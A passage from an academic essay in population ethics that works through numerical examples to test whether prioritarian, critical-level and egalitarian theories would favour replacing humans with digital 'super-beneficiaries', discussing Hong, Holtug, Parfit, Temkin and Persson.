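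Pivato's own theories are "rank-additive". In one version, we line up everyone with a life worth living from best off to worst off, apply a different curve at each place in the line, and add up the results. The theory satisfies the axiom if and only if the most that any N people could contribute is less than the upper limit on the value of outcomes as a whole. In one of his examples, the person in place n contributes

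n × (1 − exp(−r/n)),

where r is that person's lifetime welfare. The best-off person can contribute at most 1, the second at most 2 and the tenth at most 10. Other choices of curve also limit how much any number of drab lives can add, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A single bounded curve for everyone cannot do this if we add up the results.

A drawback of ranking is that the value of helping someone depends on people whom our choice does not affect. On the example curves, if a person at 100 is the best off who ever lives, raising her welfare by one unit adds practically nothing, but the same benefit adds almost 1 if a million better-off people live on a distant planet. This violates Existence Independence, which requires that the ranking of outcomes for one group not depend on the welfare, or even the existence, of anyone outside it. The axiom extends separability to populations of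 different sizes. Parfit objected to the average view on the same ground, arguing that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

Pivato accepts that this is a major problem and considers five responses. We could count only those whom our policies affect, but if a lost colony regained contact with Earth, everyone's rank would change. We could ignore the past, but then the better of two policies might have become the worse one when David Bowie died. We could count everyone whose welfare we can estimate, but then an archaeological discovery about the Achaemenid Empire could change what we ought to do. Counting only those who live after a fixed date makes ethics depend on the calendar. He therefore prefers to assign probabilities to the welfare of unobserved people and maximize expected value.

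He adds that the uncertainty matters less if the curves for different ranks have similar slopes. Above very low levels of welfare, the slopes can be similar, but the theory then differs little from prioritarianism without ranks. Ranking from the top also means that people worse off than everyone being compared have no effect, so we needn't study Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. But super-beneficiaries would enter at the top and change every human's rank.

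### Ten against one

Bounded curves solve the problem of the single Monster. The table uses the bounded curve 1 − exp(−w/100). Its last three worlds have the same total welfare.

| World | Total welfare | Value with the square root | Value with the bounded curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans at 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 63 |
| One being at 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 3,162 | just under 1 |
| 1,000 super-beneficiaries at 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | just under 1,000 |
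| 100,000 digital minds at 100 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 63,212 |

The humans outweigh the single being only on the bounded curve, and both of the larger populations outweigh the humans on every measure. The ceiling applies to each individual, so ten super-beneficiaries together contribute about 10, compared with 0.63 for the one human whose resources could sustain them. Each has 100 times the human's welfare, and the curve reduces this advantage to a factor of 1.6, but it doesn't reduce their tenfold advantage in numbers. Pivato's example curves protect humans no better, since ten super-beneficiaries contribute about 55 on them and a lone human about 1.

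The ceiling also fails to protect humans if there are enough super-beneficiaries. If everyone starts with nothing and super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, the best division on the bounded curve gives humans nothing until every super-beneficiary has reached a welfare of about 691, which takes 0.69 units of resources each. With 100 units of resources per human, 145 super-beneficiaries per human would use up everything. The η = 2 curve, by contrast, always left humans something.

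Under the bounded curve, even replacing one human with one super-beneficiary counts as an improvement, because the super-beneficiary contributes almost 1 and the human 0.63. The ceiling limits the gain from each replacement, but g still rises with welfare, so the happier being always contributes more.

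## Priority when new lives are created

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, develops an argument that, on almost every theory that measures outcomes by welfare alone, if replacing one human improves the world, replacing all of them would improve it still more. Hong rejects this conclusion and presents the argument as a challenge to people who care about welfare and also want humanity to survive.

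### One human at a time

The argument uses the running example's ratio of ten super-beneficiaries to one human. Its main premise, Beneficent Replacement, is that any possible population that includes a happy human is worse than an otherwise identical population in which ten such super-beneficiaries exist in her place.

The remaining premise is that betterness is transitive, meaning that if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

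Suppose 100 humans use all the resources in the universe. Replacing one of them with ten super-beneficiaries leaves 99 humans. Replacing another leaves 98 humans and 20 super-beneficiaries, and after 100 replacements there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. By Beneficent Replacement, each population is better than the one before, and by transitivity the last is better than all the others. Anyone who thinks an earlier population is at least as good as the last must therefore deny Beneficent Replacement or transitivity.

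Replacing humans one at a time makes it harder to object only to the end of the process. Many people might welcome the first ten super-beneficiaries and still want to keep the last ten humans. Total prioritarians, who add up g(welfare) over everyone who ever exists, cannot draw this distinction, because their theory satisfies Existence Independence, meaning that the value of a swap does not depend on who else exists. If g is the square root, each swap removes 10 and adds 1,000, a gain of 990 whether 99 other humans remain or none, and the total rises steadily from 1,000 to 100,000.

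### Why a flatter curve does not help

If g is any increasing function that gives a good life a positive value, then g(10,000) is greater than g(100), and ten times g(10,000) is greater still. The ten super-beneficiaries count 1,000 times as much as the human if g is a utilitarian's straight line, 100 times as much if it is the square root, and about 16 times as much if it is the bounded curve of Asymptotic Prioritarianism. Flatter curves bring the ratio closer to 10, but it always stays above 10 because each super-beneficiary counts for more than the human.

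Hong also considers a cap under which welfare above the highest human level adds no value. This view is no longer strictly prioritarian, since g stops rising, but it still favours replacement. Each super-beneficiary counts as much as the happiest human, so ten of them count ten times as much as that human.

Priority also lowers the standard that replacements must meet. Ten equally well-off beings have a greater total than a human at 100 only if each has welfare above 10. Under the square root, each needs only welfare above 1, and under the stronger priority of η = 0.75, only welfare above 0.01. A prioritarian of this kind would replace a flourishing human with ten beings whose lives are barely worth living, which a utilitarian would refuse to do.

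### The first units of a new life

This happens because of the way prioritarians count the welfare of a new life. *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* (Holtug 2007) explains that we can divide a person's lifetime welfare into units and give each unit less weight than the one before. Someone who already has a good life has the heavily weighted units, while a new person's welfare starts with them. If we weight welfare by its square root, giving ten more units to a human with a lifetime welfare of 100 adds about 0.5. Creating a person with a lifetime welfare of ten adds about 3.2, even though she will be much worse off than the human. Total utilitarians would be indifferent between the two.

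Possible people have no special status in this calculation, which depends only on how well off someone is or would be. Holtug adds that the calculation doesn't assume that people benefit from being brought into existence, although he believes they do.

In the running example, suppose the 100 humans have enough spare resources to raise total human welfare by 100. If they share the benefit equally, each rises from 100 to 101, which adds about 5 to the sum of square roots. Having one more child at 100 instead adds 10, and creating ten super-beneficiaries adds 1,000. The existing humans are the worst off in this last world, but their priority does not protect them, because the resources do more good by the prioritarian measure when they go to somebody new.

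The effect is even clearer with a fixed amount of welfare. Suppose 10,000 units can be split equally among any number of new lives. Under the square root, one life at 10,000 is worth 100, a hundred lives at 100 are worth 1,000, and ten thousand lives at 1 are worth 10,000. In general, n equal lives are worth 100√n, so splitting the welfare among more lives always makes the world better.

### Less welfare, spread more thinly

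If we value each person's welfare by its square root, dividing welfare among more people can be an improvement even if some is lost. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, finds it plausible that ten people at 49 would be better than five people at 100 and five with nothing, even though the total is 490 instead of 500. It is much less plausible that ten people at 49 would be better than five people at 100 when nobody else exists. Those five are equal and nobody is badly off, so there seems to be nothing for priority to correct. But the square root gives ten people at 49 a value of 70 and five at 100 a value of 50, whether or not another five exist with nothing. The philosopher Ingmar Persson calls this implication the desirability of welfare diffusion.

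Taken far enough, diffusion leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that enough drab lives outweigh any population of excellent ones. Total prioritarianism doesn't require the drab lives to have more welfare in total, as total utilitarianism does, and Holtug calls this stronger result the super-repugnant conclusion. Under the square root, 1,001 people at welfare 1 are better than 100 humans at 100, with about a tenth of the total welfare. If each person is at 0.01, 10,001 of them are enough, with about a hundredth of the humans' total.

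Digital minds that need few resources weaken the practical obstacle that Parfit saw in finite resources. Suppose that a digital mind needs 0.01 units of resources to keep running and gets 1,000 units of welfare from each unit beyond that. Because of this fixed requirement, dividing resources among ever more minds eventually stops adding value. If the value of each life is the square root of its welfare, it is best to give each mind twice what it needs to run, which leaves it with a welfare of 10. The 100 units that sustain one human could then sustain 5,000 of these minds. Their total value is about 15,800, compared with 1,000 for ten super-beneficiaries and 10 for the human. Prioritarians of this kind would therefore prefer a large number of digital minds, each with a tenth of a human's welfare, to either humans or super-beneficiaries.

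Some philosophers would not count this against the theory. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues that several influences may have distorted the intuition against it. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, prove that many theories designed to avoid the conclusion still imply it in cases that the usual definitions exclude for no good moral reason. In a working paper on the same result, Spears infers that the conclusion cannot help us choose between theories. These arguments weaken the Repugnant Conclusion as an objection to total prioritarianism, but they don't give humans any more protection from replacement under that theory.

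Holtug once thought total utilitarianism was the better theory for variable populations, but came to prefer prioritarianism because of how it treats miserable lives. If g keeps bending the same way below zero, a life at −100 makes the world worse by more than a life at 100 makes it better. On the bounded curve 1 − exp(−w/100), the bad life subtracts 1.72 and the good life adds 0.63. So if more than about 27 per cent of new minds ended up at −100 and the others at 100, it would have been better not to create any of them, whereas the threshold under total utilitarianism is 50 per cent.

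The same curve makes one mind at −10,000 so bad that 10⁴³ super-beneficiaries at 10,000 could not make up for it. This is the best reason that priority gives for caution about creating digital minds in large numbers, but it does not protect humans from replacement if engineers can reliably avoid creating miserable minds. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that we will be able to give artificial creatures whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, and argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives.

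### Restricting priority to fixed populations

Parfit, who popularized the priority view, denied that it applies to such choices. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), he considered the suggestion that we have prioritarian reasons to have children because people who never exist are badly off. He replied that we should not count people who never exist among the badly off. He wrote that principles of priority "cannot be applied" when different people would exist in the different outcomes, and that "we need other principles" for those cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had earlier suggested "quarantining" comparisons between populations of different sizes.

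The restriction leaves prioritarians free to reject the super-repugnant conclusion and to keep the priority view for sharing. But it does not imply that replacing humans would be worse, or even that it would not be better. It leaves that question to some other principle. If that principle is total utilitarianism, replacement would be better, because the super-beneficiaries' total wellbeing is 10,000,000 and the humans' is 10,000.

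Combining two principles in this way can also produce inconsistent rankings. Holtug considers a theory that gives priority to people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared, and simply adds up the welfare of people who exist in only one. Suppose that priority-weighted welfare is 20√w, so that each unit below 100 counts for more than one unit of unweighted welfare. In outcome A, Paul is at 100 and Quentin at 25. In outcome B, both are at 60. Both people exist in both outcomes, so both get priority, and B is better by about 310 to 300. In outcome C, Paul is at 60 and Rose exists at 60 instead of Quentin. C is as good as B, because Paul is equally well off in both and Rose's 60 units equal Quentin's. But when we compare A with C, Paul's extra 40 units in A count for about 45, while Rose's 60 units in C exceed Quentin's 25 in A by only 35. A is therefore better than C, even though C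 is as good as B and B is better than A.

Francis argues that prioritarians face a problem even if they don't adopt any particular theory for comparing different populations. If Ann and Ben both exist, every prioritarian should agree that welfare levels of 50 for Ann and 49 for Ben are better than 100 and 1, since Ben gains almost as much as Ann loses and is much worse off. Someone who wants to avoid welfare diffusion should add that Ann alone at 100 is at least as good as Ann at 50 and Ben at 49, because Ann is then better off, total welfare is higher and there is no inequality. By transitivity, Ann alone at 100 is better than Ann at 100 and Ben at 1. So adding Ben makes the world worse, even though his life is worth living and he takes nothing from Ann.

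Egalitarians could reply that Ben's existence introduces inequality, but prioritarians cannot, because they care about how well off each person is and not about how people compare. Prioritarians must therefore accept welfare diffusion, deny transitivity, or explain why it is bad that people like Ben exist when their lives are good for them.

### Averages and critical levels

One alternative, an average version of prioritarianism, ranks populations by the average of g(welfare) instead of the sum. Spreading the same welfare over more lives then no longer makes a population better. If g is the square root, 10,000 units of welfare give an average of 100 in one life, 10 in a hundred lives and 1 in ten thousand lives. But super-beneficiaries are individually happier than humans, so their world has a higher average, 100 against 10. Replacing any human with a super-beneficiary also raises the average.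 The theory even implies that letting one human live among 1,000 super-beneficiaries would be bad if it didn't affect them at all, since it would lower the average.

Combined views mix the total and the average. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Kamaga 2021) shows that, under a fairly mild condition, any theory in a broad class of such views that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion, on which adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good ones. Combined views also fail against Beneficent Replacement, as they did against the Monster.

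A critical level sets the bar for new lives above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prioritarian version as

V = [g(w₁) − g(l)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(l)],

where l is the critical level. Lives above l make the world better and lives below it make the world worse, even if they are worth living. Take the square root and set l at 25, so that each life contributes √w − 5. If there are 10,000 units of welfare to distribute, one life at 10,000 is worth 95 and a hundred lives at 100 are worth 500. Ten thousand lives at 1 are worth −40,000. The best possible lives are at 100, because under the square root it is always best to aim for four times the critical level. If only a fixed amount of welfare were available, a critical level of 25 would favour a population very much like the humans in our example.

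But digital minds get more welfare from the same resources, so the amount of welfare is not fixed. The table compares worlds in the running example that use the same resources, under the square root and ignoring running costs.

| World | Sum | Average | Sum with critical level 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans at 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 1,000 super-beneficiaries at 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 95,000 |
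| 100,000 digital minds at 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 10,000,000 digital minds at 1 | 10,000,000 | 1 | −40,000,000 |

Averaging and critical levels both reject the ten million drab minds. Averaging also counts the 100,000 digital minds at the human level as only as good as the 100 humans, so it protects humans from being outweighed by numbers alone. Neither theory protects humans from being replaced by super-beneficiaries.

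Raising the critical level makes things worse for humans. At 100, an ordinary human life adds nothing. Once the level passes 100, each human counts against the world, while super-beneficiaries still count in its favour. Beneficent Replacement fails only if the critical level is above 12,100. At exactly that level, one human subtracts 100 and ten super-beneficiaries together also subtract 100. At any higher level, the super-beneficiaries subtract more than the human. But then both worlds are worse than one in which nobody exists. Hong makes the same point about critical-level utilitarians, who could reject replacement in this way only by recommending extinction.

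Critical levels also face an objection unrelated to digital minds. On the bounded curve with l = 25, a population of 49 people at 20, all with lives worth living, is worse than one person in misery at −100. This violates what Francis calls the Absolute Value Principle, that any population of lives worth living is better than any population of lives worth not living. Someone who accepts this principle, transitivity, and separability for all populations cannot say that adding a good life at a level such as 20 is bad, because it would then follow that sparing one person a pinprick that would take her just below zero is more important than raising someone else from just above zero to 20.

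### Where zero lies

Prioritarians who compare populations of different sizes usually give a value of zero to a neutral life, one at welfare zero. With the strongest curves, those with η = 1 or more, no constant can do this, because g(w) falls without limit as welfare approaches zero. We have to choose a positive critical level instead. At η = 2 with a critical level of 25, a human at 100 adds 0.03 and ten super-beneficiaries at 10,000 add 0.4, so replacement is still an improvement. But one person at 0.1, whose life is just worth living, subtracts as much as 332 humans at 100 add. Strong priority protected humans when everyone already existed, but it is hard to extend to new lives, and extending it doesn't prevent replacement.

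It can also be hard to tell where the neutral level lies on a scale of welfare. Suppose lives at 90 in our example turn out to be neutral. Subtracting 90 from everyone puts humans at 10 and super-beneficiaries at 9,910. Under the square root, ten super-beneficiaries together now count for about 315 times as much as a human, up from 100 times. If the neutral level is instead 900 units lower than we thought, they count for about 33 times as much. Replacement is an improvement in both cases. This could change only if the neutral level were so high that human lives were not worth living, which would not help the case for keeping humans.

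Where we set the neutral level matters much more for digital minds with modest welfare than for super-beneficiaries. If a life's value is the square root of its welfare, ten million minds at welfare 1 are worth 10,000,000. But if we have set the neutral level two units too low, each of these lives is actually at −1, and creating them was a disaster. The same error would barely change the value of a super-beneficiary.

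Francis avoids some of this difficulty by measuring welfare in years. A life at 100 is as good as 100 years at some fixed good quality, and a life at 1 is as good as one such year. Under the square root, running one digital mind for 100 good years is then worth 10, while running 100 minds for one good year each is worth 100. A total utilitarian would value the two equally. Prioritarians of this kind would have a reason to delete each mind after a year and start another, if the new one counts as a different individual.

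### How far Hong's claim holds

In the abstract, Hong claims that every theory "on the market" that values only welfare recommends giving everything to AI systems that are far better than humans at producing it. The paper makes an exception for strong person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and it does not examine egalitarian or sufficientarian theories. The claim is therefore too strong, but it is right about the total and average versions of utilitarianism and prioritarianism. It is also right about critical-level views, unless the level is so high that adding human lives would also make an outcome worse.

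The case for Beneficent Replacement depends little on how these theories combine the welfare of different individuals. We can divide the replacement into two steps. First, one super-beneficiary exists instead of the human. This is an improvement if it matters only how well off people are, not who they are, because one life is much better and all the others are the same. Second, nine more super-beneficiaries come into existence at the same level. If adding them doesn't make the world worse, the whole replacement is an improvement. Strong person-affecting theorists reject the first step, since the human and the super-beneficiary are different individuals. The second step is doubtful if the nine extra lives make the remaining humans' position worse in some way that matters.

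Hong also makes two assumptions that favour replacement. The first is consequentialism, on which we ought to do whatever has the best outcome. People who reject it can agree that a world of super-beneficiaries would be better but deny that we should bring it about, for example because we have reason to preserve something valuable instead of replacing it with something better. The second is that super-beneficiaries certainly have welfare. If we are unsure, we can multiply the value of their lives by the probability that they do. Replacement then has the higher expected value if this probability is above 1 per cent under the square root, above 10 per cent under the cap at the human level, or above 0.1 per cent for a total utilitarian. Priority for the worse off therefore makes replacement harder to justify under this uncertainty, but only if we think digital minds are quite unlikely to have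 welfare.

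## Equality as a value and the levelling-down objection

Prioritarians judge each life by its own level, so they would not object to humans living beside far happier beings. Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, so on their view adding the first ten super-beneficiaries to a world of humans makes it worse in one respect, however good the new lives are and even if they take nothing from anyone.

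### What egalitarians value

Inequality often has bad effects, such as causing conflict, damaging people's self-respect or putting some people in the power of others, and utilitarians can object to it on those grounds. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, reserves the name "egalitarian" for people who object to inequality even when it has no such effects. He imagines a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. The people on one side have a well-being of 100, those on the other side have 200, and neither group knows that the other exists. Someone who would prefer everyone to have 145, because of the inequality itself, is an egalitarian.

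Pure egalitarians would value only equality, so they would be indifferent between everyone flourishing equally and everyone suffering equally. Pluralist egalitarians also think it better if people are better off, and weigh the two values against each other. Suppose everyone could have a welfare level of 150. Most pluralists would think it better if half were at 199 and half at 200, because the gain is large and the inequality tiny. But they would think it worse than everyone at 150 if half were at 101 and half at 200, even though the average would be slightly higher.

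Pluralists disagree about whether inequality can make an outcome worse overall when it is worse for no one. Strong egalitarians think it can, while moderate egalitarians think the benefits always outweigh the inequality. If everyone is at 100 and half of them rise to 200, moderates think the outcome has improved. Their concern for equality is not trivial, because they can still think it worse for half to be at 70 and half at 200 than for everyone to be at 100.

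A person's ranking of outcomes may not reveal whether they are an egalitarian. Prioritarian rankings satisfy the Pigou-Dalton and Continuity axioms, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any welfare-based ranking that satisfies both can be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. A prioritarian and a pluralist egalitarian might therefore rank all outcomes for a fixed population the same way and differ only in their reasons, which are the subject of the objection that follows.

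Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, object to inequality without thinking that it makes outcomes worse. They think we sometimes ought to aim at equality for another reason, usually justice. They therefore have no view about whether a world of super-beneficiaries would be better than a world of humans. They may have views about sharing, but on some versions of deontic egalitarianism, equal shares go only to those who helped produce the goods, so humans might have no claim to a share once digital minds did all the work.

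### The levelling-down objection

Suppose that half of a population is blind and nobody can restore their sight. If the other half went blind too, this inequality would disappear. Egalitarians must regard that change as in one way better, even though it would be worse for half the people and better for no one. Many people find this absurd, and Parfit called their complaint the Levelling Down Objection. The objection does not apply to policies that harm the sighted but help the blind. If surgeons could transplant one eye from each sighted newborn to a blind twin, Parfit was inclined to think that such a policy would be justified.

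Pluralists can reply that they would never blind anyone. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair that some are blind and others are not. He denies that blinding everyone would be better overall, since equality is not all that matters. Parfit thought this kind of reply insufficient, because a theory can reach the right verdicts overall and still be mistaken about which facts make outcomes better. Someone who sees nothing good in universal blindness will still reject the claim that it is better in one respect, even a minor one.

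Temkin's main reply attacks a principle that he thinks gives the objection its force. This principle, which he calls the Slogan, holds that one situation can be in some way worse or better than another only if it is in some way worse or better for somebody. In one of his counterexamples, a generation can either have children now and use up resources, or wait a few years, conserve resources and have different, happier children. Having children now is worse for nobody, since the parents gain, the children born now would not otherwise have existed, and the happier children never exist. Yet most people think it the worse choice. Temkin also imagines an afterlife in which the most evil sinners fare better than the saints. Many would find something bad in this even if the saints were no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

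Parfit thought the objection does not depend on the Slogan. We can accept that deserved punishment makes an outcome better even if it benefits no one, and still be unable to believe that there is anything good about everyone becoming equally badly off. He suggested that people who react this way may find that they cared all along about the worse off rather than about equality. But he did not think the objection decisive, and it is hard to see how it could be, since it rests on an intuition that Temkin has considered and does not share.

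An egalitarian could also accept the objection and hold that equality improves some outcomes but not others, an idea Temkin mentions without adopting. If everyone is blind, for example, the blindness might cancel the value of equality rather than outweigh it. Defenders of this view, called conditional egalitarianism, must explain when equality has value. They might say it has value only when reducing inequality benefits somebody who is worse off. But it is then unclear what equality adds to a concern for the worse off.

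### Does priority face the same objection?

Ingmar Persson argues that prioritarians are no better placed than egalitarians to answer the objection. In a talk published by the University of Oxford, he starts from the desirability of spreading welfare across more people. Prioritarians must prefer a hundred people at welfare level 1 to one person at level 100. Both outcomes have the same total welfare and no inequality, so the first must be better in some other respect. Persson's answer is that its average unit of welfare has more moral weight because it goes to someone worse off. If we remove people from the first outcome one by one, it eventually becomes worse overall than the second, but its average unit of welfare still has more weight.

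Levelling down also raises the average value of a unit of welfare, because it removes the units with the least weight. Suppose we value each being's welfare by its square root. A human at 100 and a super-beneficiary at 10,000 have a combined value of 110, an average of about 0.011 for each of their 10,100 units. If the super-beneficiary falls to 100, the combined value drops to 20, but the average over their 200 units rises to 0.1. Persson concludes that prioritarians must also see something good in levelling down.

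According to Porter's *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection* (2011), Persson assumes that anyone indifferent to the average value of benefits must also be indifferent to their overall prioritarian value. Prioritarians have good reason to reject this assumption, because they add up the weighted value of everyone's welfare, and taking something away from that sum never increases it. Taking something away can raise an average, just as the average height in a room rises when a short person leaves, but nobody has to regard that as an improvement. Persson replied in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion* (2011) that he does not think the levelling-down objection is serious for either prioritarians or egalitarians, but that prioritarians face related and more serious objections that egalitarians avoid.

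Temkin draws a more modest lesson from Persson. Prioritarians believe that a benefit of a given size improves an outcome more if it goes to someone worse off. So they already accept that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much people gain or lose. This doesn't show that equality has value, but prioritarians cannot easily reject equality on the ground that only benefits to people matter.

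### Replacing humans when inequality counts

To see what pluralist egalitarianism implies for the running example, we can subtract a penalty for inequality from total welfare:

V = W − 0.02 × D,

where W is the total and D is the sum of the gaps between every pair of beings. The weight of 0.02 is only an illustration. A world of 100 humans at 100 has no gaps, so V is 10,000.

If ten super-beneficiaries at 10,000 replace one human, total welfare rises to 109,900. But there are then 990 pairs of a human and a super-beneficiary, each with a gap of 9,900, so the penalty is about 196,000 and V falls to about −86,000. An egalitarian of this kind can therefore reject Beneficent Replacement, the premise that Hong's one-by-one argument for replacing everyone relies on.

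Rejecting the premise does not protect the humans from replacement. V falls until the 25th replacement, then rises with each one after that. From the 50th replacement onwards, V is above its starting value, and with one human left among 990 super-beneficiaries it is about 9,704,000. Replacing the last human raises it to 10,000,000. About a third of this gain is extra welfare, and the rest comes from eliminating the 990 gaps between the last human and everyone else.

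Within each of the first and last worlds, everyone is equally well off, so neither has an inequality penalty. Every pluralist egalitarian who measures inequality as zero when all are equal must therefore judge the world with more welfare better, however much weight they give to inequality.

In a world with both groups, equality can be a reason to want either one gone. When 100 humans exist, each new super-beneficiary adds 10,000 units of welfare and a penalty of 19,800, so it would be better not to create it. When 1,000 super-beneficiaries exist, each human adds 100 units of welfare and a penalty of 198,000. If all 100 humans disappeared from that world without being replaced, V would rise from about −9,790,000 to 10,000,000. If the super-beneficiaries disappeared instead, V would rise to 10,000. Anyone who values equality in this way therefore has a reason not to create super-beneficiaries,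 but if someone else creates them, valuing equality is also a reason for humans to have no more children.

The formula also implies a strong version of egalitarianism. If 100 people are at 100 and one of them rises to 101, total welfare rises by 1 and the penalty by 1.98, so V falls although nobody is worse off. A moderate version would need a weight of no more than about 0.0101 in a population of 100, but the first replacement is an overall loss only if the weight is more than about 0.0102.

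Moderates have little basis for objecting to replacement. If it doesn't matter who exists, replacing a human with one super-beneficiary is as good as raising that human's welfare from 100 to 10,000 without harming anyone, which moderates must consider an improvement. They can object only to adding the other nine super-beneficiaries.

### Other measures of inequality

The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average gap between two members of a population picked at random, divided by twice the mean. It is zero when all are equal and close to one when a single member of a large population has everything. If we value a world by its mean welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the human world scores 100 and the first replacement raises the score to about 183. Every later replacement raises it further, because in this example the score equals 100 + 9,900p², where p is the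 proportion of beings who are super-beneficiaries.

Maximin, which values a world by the welfare of its worst-off member, scores the world at 100 as long as any human remains. The first 99 replacements don't change the score, and the hundredth raises it to 10,000. Maximin is not strictly egalitarian, because it doesn't depend on how far others are above the worst off. It gives no reason against creating super-beneficiaries, but it counts heavily against a human living among them.

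The table compares the three measures.

| World | Total minus 0.02 × gaps | Mean × (1 − Gini) | Worst-off level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 humans, 10 super-beneficiaries | −86,120 | 183 | 100 |
| 75 humans, 250 super-beneficiaries | −1,205,000 | 5,958 | 100 |
| 50 humans, 500 super-beneficiaries | 55,000 | 8,282 | 100 |
| 1 human, 990 super-beneficiaries | 9,704,080 | 9,980 | 100 |
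| 1,000 super-beneficiaries | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The measures disagree about every intermediate step, but each ranks the world without humans highest. Comparing each being's welfare with its own capacity for welfare, instead of with the welfare of others, would change the size of the gaps, but two worlds in which everyone is equal would still differ only in welfare.

The choice of measure matters more when the two groups must share resources. If the 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries share 10,000 units, or 100 per human, the best division under the penalty for gaps gives everyone a welfare of about 99. Each human therefore keeps about 99 of the 100 units.

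The humans get nothing under the Gini measure. Like the "generalized-Gini" rankings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, it gives each being's welfare a fixed weight that depends on that being's rank from worst off to best off. Here a unit of welfare for the average human counts about 2.1 times as much as one for the average super-beneficiary, which is too little to make up for a thousandfold difference in efficiency. The Gini measure is moderate in Parfit's sense, since a gain to anyone always counts for something. A moderate concern for equality may therefore do less for humans than strong priority, under which the weight of a unit falls without limit as its recipient becomes better off.

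### Inequality that harms nobody

The penalty protects humans only if new, happier beings can make a world worse merely by being better off than those already there. Temkin discusses a related case of Parfit's. World A contains a group of people with good lives. World A+ contains the same group, plus extra people whose lives are worth living but less good. Temkin recalls a seminar in which several students said that A+ was worse because of the inequality, and Parfit asked how it could be worse when it was worse for no one. Temkin found this objection crushing at the time, but now thinks that he and his colleagues were too influenced by the Slogan.

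In Parfit's case, the worse-off people exist only because they were added. If super-beneficiaries were added, they would be the better-off group, and the worse-off humans would exist either way, at the same level of welfare. On Temkin's theory of equality, the humans can still have a complaint, because complaints depend on how people fare compared with others in the same outcome. A critic will say that a person has a complaint only if some alternative would have been better for them, and no alternative would have been better for the humans. Views that require such an alternative do not count the gap against creating super-beneficiaries.

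Egalitarians who think inequality is intrinsically bad cannot easily make an exception for inequality that comes from adding happier beings. Parfit points out that if a state is bad in itself, it does not matter how it came about. It doesn't matter where the beings live either, and Temkin accepts this implication. In a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants need it. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even if the inhabitants' own level and the benefit to them are the same. If so, super-beneficiaries in a distant galaxy would make the universe worse in one respect, even if nobody on Earth ever heard of them.

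The penalty can also make it better to add ten lives of misery than ten lives of bliss, which few egalitarians will welcome. If ten people at −100 join the 100 humans, V falls from 10,000 to 5,000. If ten super-beneficiaries join instead, V falls to −88,000, because they are further from everyone else in welfare than the miserable people are. This is a severe form of the sadistic conclusion, and a smaller weight on inequality would avoid it only by giving up the objection to creating super-beneficiaries.

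A different principle, the wide person-affecting principle described in the encyclopedia, would rule out the egalitarian objection altogether. It holds that one outcome cannot be better than another in any respect unless it would be better for someone if it came about, or the other would be worse for someone if that came about instead. Suppose, as the principle's defenders do, that existing can be better for someone than never existing. Then a world without super-beneficiaries cannot be better in any respect than one that adds them, since the humans fare the same in both and the super-beneficiaries would be glad to exist. But a world of only super-beneficiaries also cannot be better in any respect than one that adds some happy humans, if the super-beneficiaries fare the same in both. The principle therefore removes the egalitarian case both against creating super-beneficiaries and for humanity's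 disappearance. It does not remove the welfare that super-beneficiaries would gain by replacing humans, and Temkin's rejection of person-affecting principles does not reduce that gain.

Egalitarians must also decide whether equality is good or inequality is merely bad. In the same talk at the University of Oxford, Persson describes a view on which unjust inequality makes an outcome worse but equality adds no value. That view seems better for anyone who hopes to protect humans. The 100 humans form 4,950 pairs of equals and the 1,000 super-beneficiaries form 499,500, so if each pair added value, equality would be a further reason for replacement.

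### Holding digital minds to the human level

Levelling down existing digital minds would mean reducing their welfare to the human level without benefiting humans. If 100 humans live beside 1,000 super-beneficiaries, this would destroy 9,900,000 units of welfare. Under the penalty for gaps, V would still rise from about −9,790,000 to 110,000, so a strong egalitarian would have to favour it. A moderate would oppose it but would see something good in it. The objection seems at least as powerful here as in the case of the blind, because the humans are doing well and would gain nothing.

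People may have reasons besides equality to limit what digital minds have. Resources taken from super-beneficiaries could go to humans, and very well-off minds might gain power over humans and use it badly. If the limits benefit humans in either way, they are not levelling down in Parfit's sense, and prioritarians and utilitarians can also weigh that benefit.

Engineers might instead design digital minds from the start to be no happier than humans. If these were different individuals from the super-beneficiaries who could have existed, nobody would lose any welfare, so the usual objection that levelling down is bad for someone would not apply. But Temkin's example of a generation that could have happier children by waiting counts against this choice. Most people think having the less happy children is worse, even though it is worse for nobody. By the same reasoning, it would be worse to create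 minds with a welfare level of 100 when the same resources could sustain minds at 10,000.

Such a design rule would not protect humans either. If ten digital minds at welfare level 100 replace one human, everyone is equally well off and total welfare rises from 10,000 to 10,900. Each further replacement adds another 900, so the first replacement, which the penalty for inequality had ruled out, becomes as acceptable as the last.

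## Thresholds of enough

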